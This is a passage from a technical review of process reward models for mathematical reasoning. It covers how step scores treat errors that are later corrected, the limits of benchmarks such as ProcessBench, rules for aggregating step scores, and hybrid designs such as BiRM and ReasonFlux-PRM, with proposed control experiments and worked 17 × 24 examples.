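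Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, also placed step boundaries at points of high uncertainty. Their 72-billion-parameter PRM was more accurate on ProcessBench than two standard methods that they retrained on the same data and base model. But their method also generates new branches at those points, so the gain could come from the sampling rather than the boundaries. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) varied only step size, but in the rewards used to train a policy model, not in training a PRM. Steps of 350 tokens gave 86.5% on MATH500, and steps of 150 tokens gave 83.6%.

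If the HRM's lead came from learning about repairs, it should be larger when the training data contain more of them. But in Wang and colleagues' results, the lead is much larger with human labels, which include almost no repairs, than with tree-search labels, which can include them. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out some learning about repairs, but it makes such learning unlikely to be the main cause.

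### Experiments that would separate them

No published study seems to have run the necessary controls on the HRM or CFPRM. Three would distinguish most of the explanations.

| Source of the lead | PRM with duplicated single steps | HRM without repair pairs | Test only on repaired trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More examples | matches the HRM | keeps its lead | no special advantage |
| Label weights | matches if it repeats the same labels | keeps its lead | no special advantage |
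| Boundary tolerance | falls short | keeps its lead | no special advantage |
| Learning about repairs | falls short | loses its lead | a larger lead than elsewhere |

The duplication control would replace every merged step $s_i + s_{i+1}$ with a second copy of the ordinary example for $s_{i+1}$, so the PRM would train on the same labels, the same number of times, as the HRM. Training another PRM with the same number of extra copies, drawn at random from all steps, would separate the effect of adding more examples from the effect of giving some steps more weight.

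The second control would remove merged steps in which a good step follows a bad one and replace them with other positive pairs, keeping the size and label balance the same. With human labels, it needs two versions because the HRM's label table treats neutral steps as negative. One would remove only the negative-then-positive pairs, and the other would also remove the neutral-then-positive pairs.

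Neither control needs new labels. If the labels come from tree search, one run of each control would take about a tenth of the computation that the search used.

Testing on repairs requires more care because step-level search usually discards an error before the policy model can repair it. Researchers could instead give both reward models the same partial solutions, each ending in a known error, with two possible next steps. One would correct the error, and the other would reason soundly from the wrong result. Researchers would then measure how often each model scores the correction higher. With 400 partial solutions and success rates near 70%, the difference between the models would have a standard error of about 3 points. The second option is essential because a model that had learned to approve any sensible step after an error would also score the correction highly.

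## How should a score treat an error that is later corrected?

When a solution corrects its own error, a reward model can score the wrong step, the step that corrects it, or the whole solution. In the earlier calculation of 17 × 24, step 2 reads "340 + 78 = 418" and step 3 reads "17 × 4 is 68, so 408". One can consistently judge step 2 wrong, step 3 right, and the whole solution good enough to use but not to print in a textbook. Forgiving and strict methods disagree less than they seem to, because forgiving methods mostly judge the correction in step 3, while strict methods mostly judge the error in step 2.

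### Credit for the repairing step

Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the First Error*, give two rules for labelling a step that comes after an error:

- Error propagation: the step is wrong if it builds on the error and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach.
- Error cessation: the step is correct if it corrects the error or introduces a new approach that is itself free of errors.

Under these rules, "17 × 4 is 68, so 408" counts as correct, and "Half of 418 is 209" counts as wrong even though the division is right. The HRM's label rule copies the last step's label, so the annotator decides the second case. Step 2 stays labeled wrong under both of Yang and colleagues' rules.

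OpenAI's reasoning model o1 applied the rules, and human checkers accepted 96.3% of its judgments, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues then trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million samples. They did this because of how three public PRMs had performed in a test on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The table shows how often each PRM recognised the solutions as correct.

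| PRM | Solutions without errors | Solutions with an error and its repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

These drops are large, but part of each may not be a fault. Yang and colleagues don't say how they turned step scores into a verdict on the whole solution. If every step had to score well, a PRM that rightly rejected the wrong step would fail the test. Solutions with repairs are probably also longer, which gives a PRM more chances to reject a sound step by mistake. If it had a 2% chance of doing so at each step, it would pass 87% of flawless seven-step solutions but only 67% of flawless twenty-step ones.

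The new PRM does better than the five PRMs that Yang and colleagues compared it with, though not always by much. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, it reaches 81.6% and the next best PRM reaches 77.8%, a difference of 19 problems, or about 1.5 standard errors. In step-level search with eight candidates, it leads by one point. In classifying single steps, its F1 score is 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the next best, but the test labels follow the same rules as its training labels, which gives it an advantage.

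The other PRMs fail that step test in two opposite ways. Three of them, including Qwen's, accept nearly all the correct steps, but more than a third of the steps they accept are wrong. The Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs reject almost two thirds of the correct steps, and only this pattern looks like a failure to give credit for corrected errors.

As a control, Yang and colleagues also trained a PRM on the same solutions with labels only up to the first error. Its best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 was 78.0%, compared with 79.2% for the version with labels for every step. When they gave the first-error version more solutions, so that both had the same number of labels, it also reached 79.2%, and it was slightly ahead with 16 or 32 candidates. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, the fully labelled version led by one or two problems. Labels after the first error are therefore useful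 because they provide more training signal from each solution, but on MATH500 they were no more useful than the same number of labels up to the first error.

The evidence for the forgiving rules looks somewhat better on harder problems. The new PRM's lead over the average of the others grows from 0.4 points on GSM8K to 7.1 on OlympiadBench, and words such as "reconsider" are about three times as frequent in the OlympiadBench solutions. One would expect this if credit for repairs helps. But those solutions are also much longer, and the new PRM was trained on longer solutions than the others, which could also explain its larger lead. Accuracy on the set with repairs would separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues report it only for the three older PRMs.

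### No credit for the error

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* criticizes the hard Monte Carlo label, which is positive if even one continuation succeeds. If the policy model often checks its work, later corrections give many wrong steps positive labels. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism, so the two papers agree on step 2, although their positions look opposed.

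The paper's remedy counts a continuation as a failure for a step if it had to correct that step, as judged by a second language model. Suppose three of eight continuations from "340 + 78 = 418" reach 408, all by replacing 78 with 68. Relabelling changes the step's hard label from positive to negative. The step that makes the correction keeps its positive label because no later step has to correct it.

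The paper compares its labels with the human ones in PRM800K. When a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the continuations and another copy judges them, relabelling raises F1 from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. Because relabelling can only turn positive labels into negative ones, these figures imply that it correctly marks a further 13% of all steps as wrong, but also marks as wrong a further 6% that the human annotators had accepted. That is a good trade, although nearly a third of the labels still disagree with the human ones. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, F1 reaches 0.709 and accuracy 71.0%.

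PRMs trained on the new labels are much better at finding errors, with an average F1 of 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for plain Monte Carlo labels. Three further rounds of training, in which the PRM's own score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a threshold, raise the F1 to 57.4. Those rounds mainly address sound steps that got negative labels because the policy model failed later, so only the gain from relabelling, about half of the total, relates to corrected errors.

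One of the paper's examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution treats 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37) and ends with 3 + 481 = 484. The PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels scores the false claim at 88.9 out of 100, and the final version scores it at 35.8. The final version also scores the addition at only 28.7. The sum is correct, so the low score amounts to error propagation.

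The gains are smaller when the PRM chooses among eight complete solutions. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems for four sizes of Qwen2.5 policy model.

| Policy model | Single greedy answer | Majority of 8 | PRM, Monte Carlo labels | PRM, relabelled | PRM, relabelled and retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 59.8% | 66.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
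| 7B | 68.8% | 72.1% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| 14B | 72.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| 32B | 77.9% | 75.1% | 69.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |

Relabelling helps with every policy model, by 1.1 to 5.4 points. But the finished PRM is about level with majority voting, and with the largest policy model a single greedy answer beats both. A PRM that detects errors better doesn't necessarily choose better answers, partly because a solution with a wrong step can still have the right answer.

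Self-correction also makes Monte Carlo labels depend heavily on which model writes the continuations. Yang and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Llama model label the same 1,000 solutions, and the labels matched on only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. Labelling about a million steps this way took roughly 23,000 GPU-hours. When o1 labelled the same solutions instead, best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.0% to 78.6% for the Qwen policy model and from 43.6% to 51.8% for the Llama one.

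### Can a solution become valid again?

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* has a stricter rule, under which a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong. Read literally, the rule rejects step 3 of the multiplication too.

The paper limits the rule to reasoning without self-correction, and an appendix proposes how to extend it. The idea is to judge only the argument that the solution currently relies on. After step 2, that argument contains 78 and 418. Step 3 withdraws both and puts 68 and 408 in their place, so the PRM would score a cleaned-up text:

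> 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4. 340 + 68 = 408.

The estimated chance of an error should then fall, and the size of the fall would measure how much step 3 helped. The paper raises this possibility but doesn't test it. A program would have to work out what each correction withdraws, and that may be as hard as judging the steps.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the PRM itself. At each point the solution is either valid or contains an unresolved error. For every step $t$ the model predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step makes a valid solution invalid, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it makes an invalid solution valid again. If $p_t$ is the probability that the solution is valid after step $t$, then

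$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

So the state can return to valid. Suppose $p_1$ is 0.97 in the multiplication. If step 2 has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05, $p_2$ is 0.10. If step 3 has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, $p_3$ is 0.90. With every repair probability set to zero, the formula becomes

$$p_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-\alpha_j),$$

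which can never rise, and $p_3$ would be 0.09. The weakest-link rule is thus a special case of this model in which nothing can be repaired.

PRM800K has almost no labelled repairs, so Gan and colleagues add solutions labelled only by whether they succeed. If an early step looks wrong but the solution still succeeds, training raises the repair probabilities of the steps that follow. An error that didn't affect the answer may therefore look like one that was repaired. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using a dataset whose creators had already filtered out doubtful solutions.

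Training the model with the repair probability fixed at zero lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in best-of-N, 3.3 in beam search and 2.2 when the scores served as training rewards. It also lowered the F1 score on ProcessBench by 1.3. In about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps labelled by a language model, repair probabilities were generally higher where an invalid solution became valid than where it stayed invalid.

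The trained model carries less memory from step to step than the formula suggests. Rearranging it gives

$$p_t = \beta_t + (1-\alpha_t-\beta_t)\,p_{t-1},$$

so the factor $1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$ measures how much the previous state matters. Its median is 0.092. At a typical step, changing the previous state from certainly invalid to certainly valid would raise the new score by only 0.09. The network reads the whole text before it predicts either probability, so it can notice an unresolved error directly, and that seems to do most of the work. In this respect the model is closer to an ordinary PRM with well-chosen labels than its design implies.

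Set side by side, the methods differ on fewer points than their names suggest.

| Method | Wrong step, corrected later | Repairing step | Step that builds on the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo hard labels | correct if any continuation succeeds | correct if any continuation succeeds | correct if any continuation succeeds |
| Relabelled Monte Carlo | wrong | correct | wrong if every success had to revise it |
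| Error propagation and cessation | wrong | correct | wrong |
| State propagation | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Weakest link, without the extension | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Only plain Monte Carlo labels fail to penalize the wrong step, and only the unextended weakest-link rule penalizes the repair. The methods in the three middle rows penalize the wrong step but not the repair. This seems the right default, because a later correction changes what the solution relies on, but the step that says 17 × 4 = 78 is still wrong.

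### Why ProcessBench can't measure credit for repairs

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the usual test for PRMs, contains 3,400 solutions. For each one, the PRM must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. At least three experts had to agree on each label. Models are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. The experts stopped at the first error because the correctness of later steps is often debatable, as with the subtraction in the pencil problem.

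This means the benchmark doesn't test whether a PRM can detect a correction. Suppose one PRM scores the three steps of the multiplication at 0.95, 0.08 and 0.05, and another scores them at 0.95, 0.08 and 0.93. Both place the first error at step 2, so both get full marks, although only the second gives the corrected step a high score. A PRM that located the first error and scored every later step at random would also get full marks.

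In the benchmark, the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain an error is 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Some of these errors were later corrected and others didn't affect the answer, but the labels don't distinguish the two. These solutions are a risk for methods that learn from final answers alone, which treat them as correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tests its training method by mixing flawed solutions into those labelled correct. F1 falls only from 64.3 to 62.0 when flawed solutions make up 20% of that group, but their natural share is well above 20% on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

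Most other benchmarks for process reward models have the same limit. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) surveys several that test whether a model can find the first error, in subjects from school arithmetic to medicine. It also describes PRMBench, which labels every step by type of error, but a language model creates those errors by altering solutions. PRM800K is little help because its phase 2 solutions stop at the first error, and Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in its phase 1 test set. That count probably explains why Wang and colleagues' accuracies for the HRM are multiples of 1/90.

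DeltaBench comes closer to testing how a score handles repairs. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, divided 1,236 long solutions from reasoning models into sections. For each section, annotators recorded whether it contains an error, whether it reflects on earlier work and whether that reflection is correct. A test of repairs needs the last label, but the published metrics use only the error labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gets an F1 score of 29.2% on those, so it has trouble with long reasoning even when repairs aren't tested.

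DeltaBench may treat corrected errors in the opposite way from ProcessBench. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), its labels omit errors that the solution may later have corrected. A PRM that flags such an error would then lose marks on DeltaBench for a judgment that ProcessBench rewards. The paper's own set of 2,030 labelled sentences includes corrected errors, but it tests whether a system finds the errors, not whether it recognises the corrections.

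Two benchmarks for policy models contain parts that could help test reward models. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives a model a wrong step and checks whether it backtracks, admits the mistake and reaches the right answer. Its successful and failed continuations could form the pairs needed for such a test, in which the same error is followed by a repair in one case and by more wrong reasoning in the other. *THINK-Bench* (2025) defines a correct reflection as one that reaches a true conclusion and uses a new insight to find the earlier mistake or confirm the earlier result, so a sentence such as "wait, let me check that again" wouldn't count by itself.

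The closest things to a direct test so far are the 800 solutions that Yang and colleagues labelled under their own rules and the 10,000 step pairs from Gan and colleagues. Each team built its set to evaluate its own method, and neither reports a simple accuracy figure for steps that correct an earlier error.

### Turning the step scores into one number

Even if everyone agreed on the step scores, different aggregation rules could still give the same solution different overall scores. The second row below is a solution with an error at step 2 that is repaired at step 3. The other rows are a clean solution and one that carries the error through to the end.

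| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| Error, then repair | 0.9, 0.2, 0.85, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| Error, no repair | 0.9, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.34 | 0.1 |

The minimum and the product score the repaired solution close to the failed one, while the last-step rule gives it the same score as the clean one. The mean puts it in between, but the result depends on the solution's length. One score of 0.2 among twenty steps, with the rest at 0.9, gives a mean of 0.87, so routine steps in a long solution can dilute a serious error. The product penalizes long solutions even when every step is sound. At 0.95 per step, twenty steps give 0.36 and five give 0.77.

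These comparisons also depend on whether the PRM gives lower scores to later steps that build on an error. If it judges each step in isolation, the unrepaired solution might score 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, because every later step follows correctly from the wrong number. Its mean is 0.73, slightly above that of the repaired solution, and its last-step score is 0.9. No aggregation rule can recover whether the later steps rely on the wrong number, because the step scores don't include that information.

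If a PRM followed the weakest-link definition perfectly, its scores could only fall, so the last score would always be the lowest and it would not matter whether the minimum or the last step was used. This caused a problem in training when *The Weakest Link Tells It All* first tried to learn from final answers by scoring each solution by its worst step. The PRM soon predicted almost no risk of error anywhere except at the last step, which was enough to fit the labels but in effect made it an ORM.

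The paper's replacement is a weighted average. If $e_t$ is the predicted probability of an error by step $t$, the verdict is

$$\sum_t w_t e_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(e_t/a)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/a)}.$$

A large $a$ gives nearly the mean of the $e_t$, and a small $a$ gives nearly their maximum, which corresponds to the minimum of the step scores. If $e_t$ is one minus the score of step $t$, the repaired solution in the table gets an error probability of 0.39 with $a = 1$ and 0.74 with $a = 0.2$. The paper uses this rule only in training and multiplies the step scores when it ranks solutions.

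The right rule depends on what the user wants to know:

- To choose a final answer, the last score is the natural one, provided that it takes account of any unresolved error. Yang and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both rank solutions this way.
- To certify a proof or a calculation that others will read line by line, the minimum is better, since one false line is enough to spoil it. If the reader will see only a cleaned-up version, the minimum should cover the steps that remain. For the repaired solution above, that gives 0.85.
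- The product makes sense when the scores are probabilities that each step is correct given that the earlier ones are, which is close to how OpenAI's researchers interpreted it. It then estimates the chance that the solution contains no error at all, repaired or not.
- The mean has no such interpretation and is safest for comparing solutions of similar length.

### When the correction leaves no trace

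People who oversee a model need to know how often it makes errors as well as how often it ends up correct. Suppose a policy model makes an error in 200 of 1,000 solutions and repairs 180 of them. Under the last-step rule, only the 20 unrepaired solutions score low, so the model seems to make errors in 2% of solutions instead of 20%. If harder problems then lower the repair rate from 90% to 60%, failures rise from 20 to 80, even though the model makes errors no more often. Overseers who had seen the repaired errors would have known how much the model's results depended on repairs.

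That dependence is risky because reflection often doesn't help. He et al. found that about 68% of the reflections in the long solutions they studied didn't lead to the right answer.

Hidden errors also slow down a person checking the reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* argues that missing an error is worse than flagging a sound step by mistake. A false alarm adds one more step to check, while a missed error can mislead the reader or force them to search the whole text.

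A corrected error can be lost in the step labels as well as in aggregation. With plain Monte Carlo labels, the wrong step may score well because the policy model usually recovers from it, and then even the minimum step score shows no sign of the error. An overseer who wants to find corrected errors therefore needs step labels that mark them as wrong.

Given such labels, we only need to keep the last score and the minimum. In the table, these are 0.9 and 0.85 for the clean solution, 0.9 and 0.2 for the repaired one, and 0.1 and 0.1 for the failed one. The last score helps us decide whether to use the answer, and a low minimum shows which step to read first.

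## What other reward models combine coarse and fine scores?

The HRM scores at most two steps at a time, never the whole solution. Other reward models do score the whole solution, either by adding a whole-solution score to the step scores or by training the step scores to predict the final result. In many of these models, a later correction can raise the solution's total score, but in the HRM, whether it can depends entirely on the aggregation rule.

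### Adding a score for the whole solution

BiRM, the reward model in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, scores a partial solution both for how sound it is so far and for how likely it is to succeed. The idea comes from A\*, a search algorithm that finds the cheapest route by adding the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost that remains. After step $t$, BiRM computes

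$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t).$$

Here $g$ combines the correctness scores of steps 1 to $t$, for example by multiplying them. $h$ is the estimated probability of reaching the right answer from step $t$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of $h$. Two small output layers on the same language model produce the correctness scores and $h$, and training minimises the squared errors of both. The large language model DeepSeek-V3 supplied the correctness labels. The labels for $h$ are Monte Carlo scores from eight continuations per step.

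In the 17 × 24 example, suppose the three steps have correctness scores of 0.97, 0.08 and 0.93, and the chance of success is 0.75 after the first step, 0.5 after the error and 1 after the correction. With $\beta = 1$ and the product as the rule for $g$:

| After step | $g$ | $h$ | $f$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.72 |
| 2 (error) | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 3 (correction) | 0.07 | 1 | 1.07 |

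The correction can't raise $g$, but it raises $h$, which restores part of the score. A flawless solution would get 2. Because $g$ lies between 0 and 1, an earlier error can lower the score by at most 1 point out of $1+\beta$. In the paper's tests, $\beta$ ranged from 1 to 3.5, so the largest possible penalty ranged from half the maximum score to about a fifth.

For a complete solution, $h$ estimates whether the answer is right, so in best-of-N BiRM adds an ORM's score to a PRM's.

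*ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution's strategy instead of forecasting its result. Zou and colleagues designed it for systems such as DeepSeek-R1, which write a long, untidy "thinking trajectory" and then a short final response. The thinking often includes false starts and corrections, and PRMs trained on tidy solutions are poor at scoring it. When they used Math-Shepherd's PRM to choose solutions for fine-tuning another model, that model did worse on all four test sets than when the solutions were chosen at random.

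For each thinking step $s_t$, given the question $x$ and the final response $a$, the training label combines three scores:

$$r_t^{\text{align}} = \text{sim}(\Phi(s_t), \Phi(a_t)), \qquad r_t^{\text{qual}} = J(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}, a),$$

$$r_t^{\text{coh}} = \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s_t))/\tau)}{\sum_{s'} \exp(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s'))/\tau)}.$$

$\Phi$ turns text into a vector, and sim is cosine similarity. Alignment compares a thinking step with the same-numbered step in the final response. Quality is a rating by a strong language model, such as GPT-4o. Coherence compares a step's similarity to the previous step with its similarity to steps $s'$ from unrelated solutions, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharp the comparison is. The step label is an average of the three scores, weighted by a softmax over those scores.

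This weighting favours higher scores. If a step scores 0.8 for alignment, 0.8 for coherence and 0 for quality, a plain average gives 0.53, but the softmax gives 0.65. A step that is wrong but on topic can therefore get a fairly good label. The alignment score also assumes that the thinking and the response have matching steps, and any detour or correction in the thinking breaks the match.

For the trajectory score, GPT-4o first summarises the whole output as a template, a short list of the main moves in the solution. A policy model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tries to solve the problem five times by following the template. If $c$ of the five attempts succeed, the score is

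$$r^{\text{final}} = \frac{c}{5}.$$

The template can leave out a mistake that the solution later corrects, so the mistake need not lower this score. But the score also depends on the problem's difficulty, since the policy model may solve an easy problem even with a poor template. Difficulty doesn't affect how the reward model ranks solutions to the same problem, but it can affect which training examples the model selects from many problems.

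The reward model learns both levels together. If $\hat r_t$ is its predicted score for thinking step $t$ and $\hat r$ its predicted score for the whole output, training minimises

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{step}}}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat r_t - r_t^{\text{step}}\right)^2 + \lambda_{\text{final}}\left(\hat r - r^{\text{final}}\right)^2,$$

where the two constants $\lambda$ set the weight of each level. At test time, the overall score is the mean of the predicted step scores plus $\alpha$ times the predicted trajectory score. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, one bad step among $T$ lowers the mean by at most $1/T$, so a corrected error costs little in a long solution.

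Unlike an ordinary PRM, the reward model takes the final response $a$ as input when it scores a step, so later text can change the score of an earlier step. If the response abandons a number from step 2, the model can take this into account when it scores step 2. However, these scores can't guide the thinking as the policy model writes it, because the response doesn't exist yet.

Zou and colleagues report scores for two solutions to a problem that asks for the largest value of $-a^2 + 1/b^2$ when $a$ is between −6 and −2 and $b$ is between 3 and 5. One solution sets out to minimise $-a^2$ when it should maximise it. That step scores 0.297, the next two thinking steps also score below 0.3, and the whole solution scores 0.197. The other solution states that $b^2$ is smallest when $b$ is largest, but then uses the correct value, $b = 3$. The step with the false statement scores 0.667, the next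 one 0.993 and the whole solution 0.949. The scores thus distinguish an error that spoils the answer from one that doesn't. Neither solution contains an error that the policy model explicitly corrects.

### How much does the coarse score add?

BiRM has the best ablation because the paper also tests one model with only correctness labels and another with only Monte Carlo labels. The table shows best-of-N accuracy, averaged over three mathematics test sets and over N = 128, 256 and 512.

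| Base model | Majority vote | ORM | Correctness only | Forecast only | BiRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 64.7% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.4% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 54.1% |

Combining the two signals scores 1.1 to 2.6 points higher than using the better one alone. They seem to complement each other, since on PRMBench the correctness model was better at detecting errors in early steps and the forecasting model was better in later ones. BiRM also beat both the ORM and the PRM in 34 of 36 beam-search comparisons, with one tie and one loss.

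Some of this gain may come from tuning. The researchers used a separate $\beta$ for each of the nine combinations of base model and test set, and the paper does not explain how they chose the values. If they chose them on the test problems, the results are too favourable to BiRM. The gain also does not depend entirely on training the two parts together. When the researchers applied the same formula to scores from reward models that another team had trained, best-of-256 accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 56.6% for the PRM alone and 51.4% for the ORM alone.

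The forecast also works with labels that take less compute to produce than Monte Carlo labels. With the 7B model on MATH500 at N = 512, BiRM scored 63.4% with Monte Carlo labels and 61.1% with each solution's outcome label copied to all its steps. Both scores are above the PRM's 58.4%.

The evidence for ReasonFlux-PRM's trajectory score is weaker. Zou and colleagues varied its weight, $\alpha$, when selecting 1,000 solutions on which to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

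| Test set | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% |

Accuracy improves when $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 0.8, but the gain is only four problems on each of the AIME sets, which have 30 and 15 problems. The largest difference on MATH500 is about 1.5 standard errors. Zou and colleagues didn't set $\alpha$ to zero or train a version without the trajectory loss. The table therefore supports giving the trajectory score a substantial weight, but it doesn't measure what the score adds to a model built on step scores alone.

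As a whole, ReasonFlux-PRM does well in all three of its uses. In data selection, a model fine-tuned on its 1,000 choices averaged 51.4% over four test sets, compared with 46.7% for 1,000 examples chosen by people and 44.1% for those chosen by Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM. The clearest single gain over the human choices is on MATH500, from 78.8% to 84.8%, or about 2.5 standard errors. (The abstract's average gain of 12.1% must refer to some weaker baseline, which it doesn't name.)

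In reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues added the score to the usual check of the final answer. Average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 36.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 56.3% to 61.3% for a version of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Using Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM instead gave 33.4% and 58.5%, respectively. These figures are more reliable than the data-selection results because each is a mean of 16 runs. In best-of-N, they report an average gain of 6.3%, and accuracy kept rising up to N = 16, whereas accuracy with other PRMs levelled off.

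Several details of the data-selection experiment are unclear. The main result is 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 84.8% on MATH500, but no single value of $\alpha$ in the ablation gives both scores. The main text describes a pool of 59,000 solutions from Google's Gemini, whereas an appendix describes selecting from 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. If the reward models selected from different pools, the comparison partly measures the difference between the pools. The paper also gives two sizes for the reward model's own training set, 10,000 examples in the introduction and 1,000 in the appendix.

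### Deriving step scores from the final result

BiRM and ReasonFlux-PRM need a language model to judge individual steps. Two designs from April 2026 instead derive step scores from what is known about the final result.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how far a step moves a language model towards the right answer $A$ and away from $M$ wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

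$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}.$$

The labelling model only computes probabilities for answers it is given, so it does not generate continuations. When there is one wrong answer, the score is the change in the log odds of the right answer against it.

For 17 × 24, suppose the model initially gives 408 a probability of 0.3 and 418 a probability of 0.1, so the odds in favor of 408 are 3 to 1. After "340 + 78 = 418", the probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.4. The odds fall to 1 to 4, and the step scores $\log(0.25/3) = -2.5$. After "17 × 4 is 68, so 408", the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.05. The odds are now 16 to 1, and the step scores $\log(16/3) = 1.7$. The correction gets a good score without changing the error's bad score. As written, the formula compares the question plus one step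 with the question alone, so a step's score can't depend on whether the solution had already gone wrong.

The method needs the wrong answers. The trained PRM's AUC was 0.42 when the formula included only the right answer, and 0.77 when it included both the right answer and the wrong answers. AUC is the chance that the PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

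Lee and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the score approximates the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. But a divergence can't be negative, and their scores range from about −3 to 3. The derivation also assumes that the right answer is a typical output of the model after it has read the step. This isn't true when the step misleads the model, so the interpretation holds at best for good steps.

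The coarse part of the method is a Monte Carlo score for the first step, where the local scores are noisy because the model is still far from an answer. Every later step gets the local score. The two kinds of label therefore never apply to the same step, unlike in BiRM. Lee and colleagues tried using Monte Carlo scores for more of the early steps:

| Steps with Monte Carlo labels | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score | MATH500, best of 8 | Labelling time |
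| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2% | 16% |
| First | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4% | 30% |
| First two | 35.8 | 58.9 | 47.0% | 44% |
| First three | 36.6 | 56.7 | 56.6% | 56% |
| All | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4% | 100% |

A Monte Carlo label for the first step adds about two points on the error-detection tests and six problems on MATH500, but nearly doubles the labelling time. Further Monte Carlo labels bring no consistent improvement. The 56.6% on MATH500 is far above the neighbouring results, and the paper doesn't explain it. As a control, Lee and colleagues kept the Monte Carlo label for the first step and gave the later steps random labels, and the ProcessBench score fell to 18.7. So most of the performance comes from the local signal, and the global signal adds a small improvement.

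Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, starts from the kind of reward model that developers use to train chatbots. Such a model learns from pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model preferred, and training uses only its score at the last token. Its scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. Temporally coherent reward modelling makes them meaningful by adding two penalties to the loss. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $K$ is the last token, the penalties are

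$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K}(r_k - r_K)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_{k-1} - r_k)^2.$$

In each term, training holds the later score fixed and moves the earlier one towards it. At the ideal solution, every $r_k$ equals the expected final score given the text so far, so the fine scores are forecasts of the coarse one. Both come from the same output of the same model.

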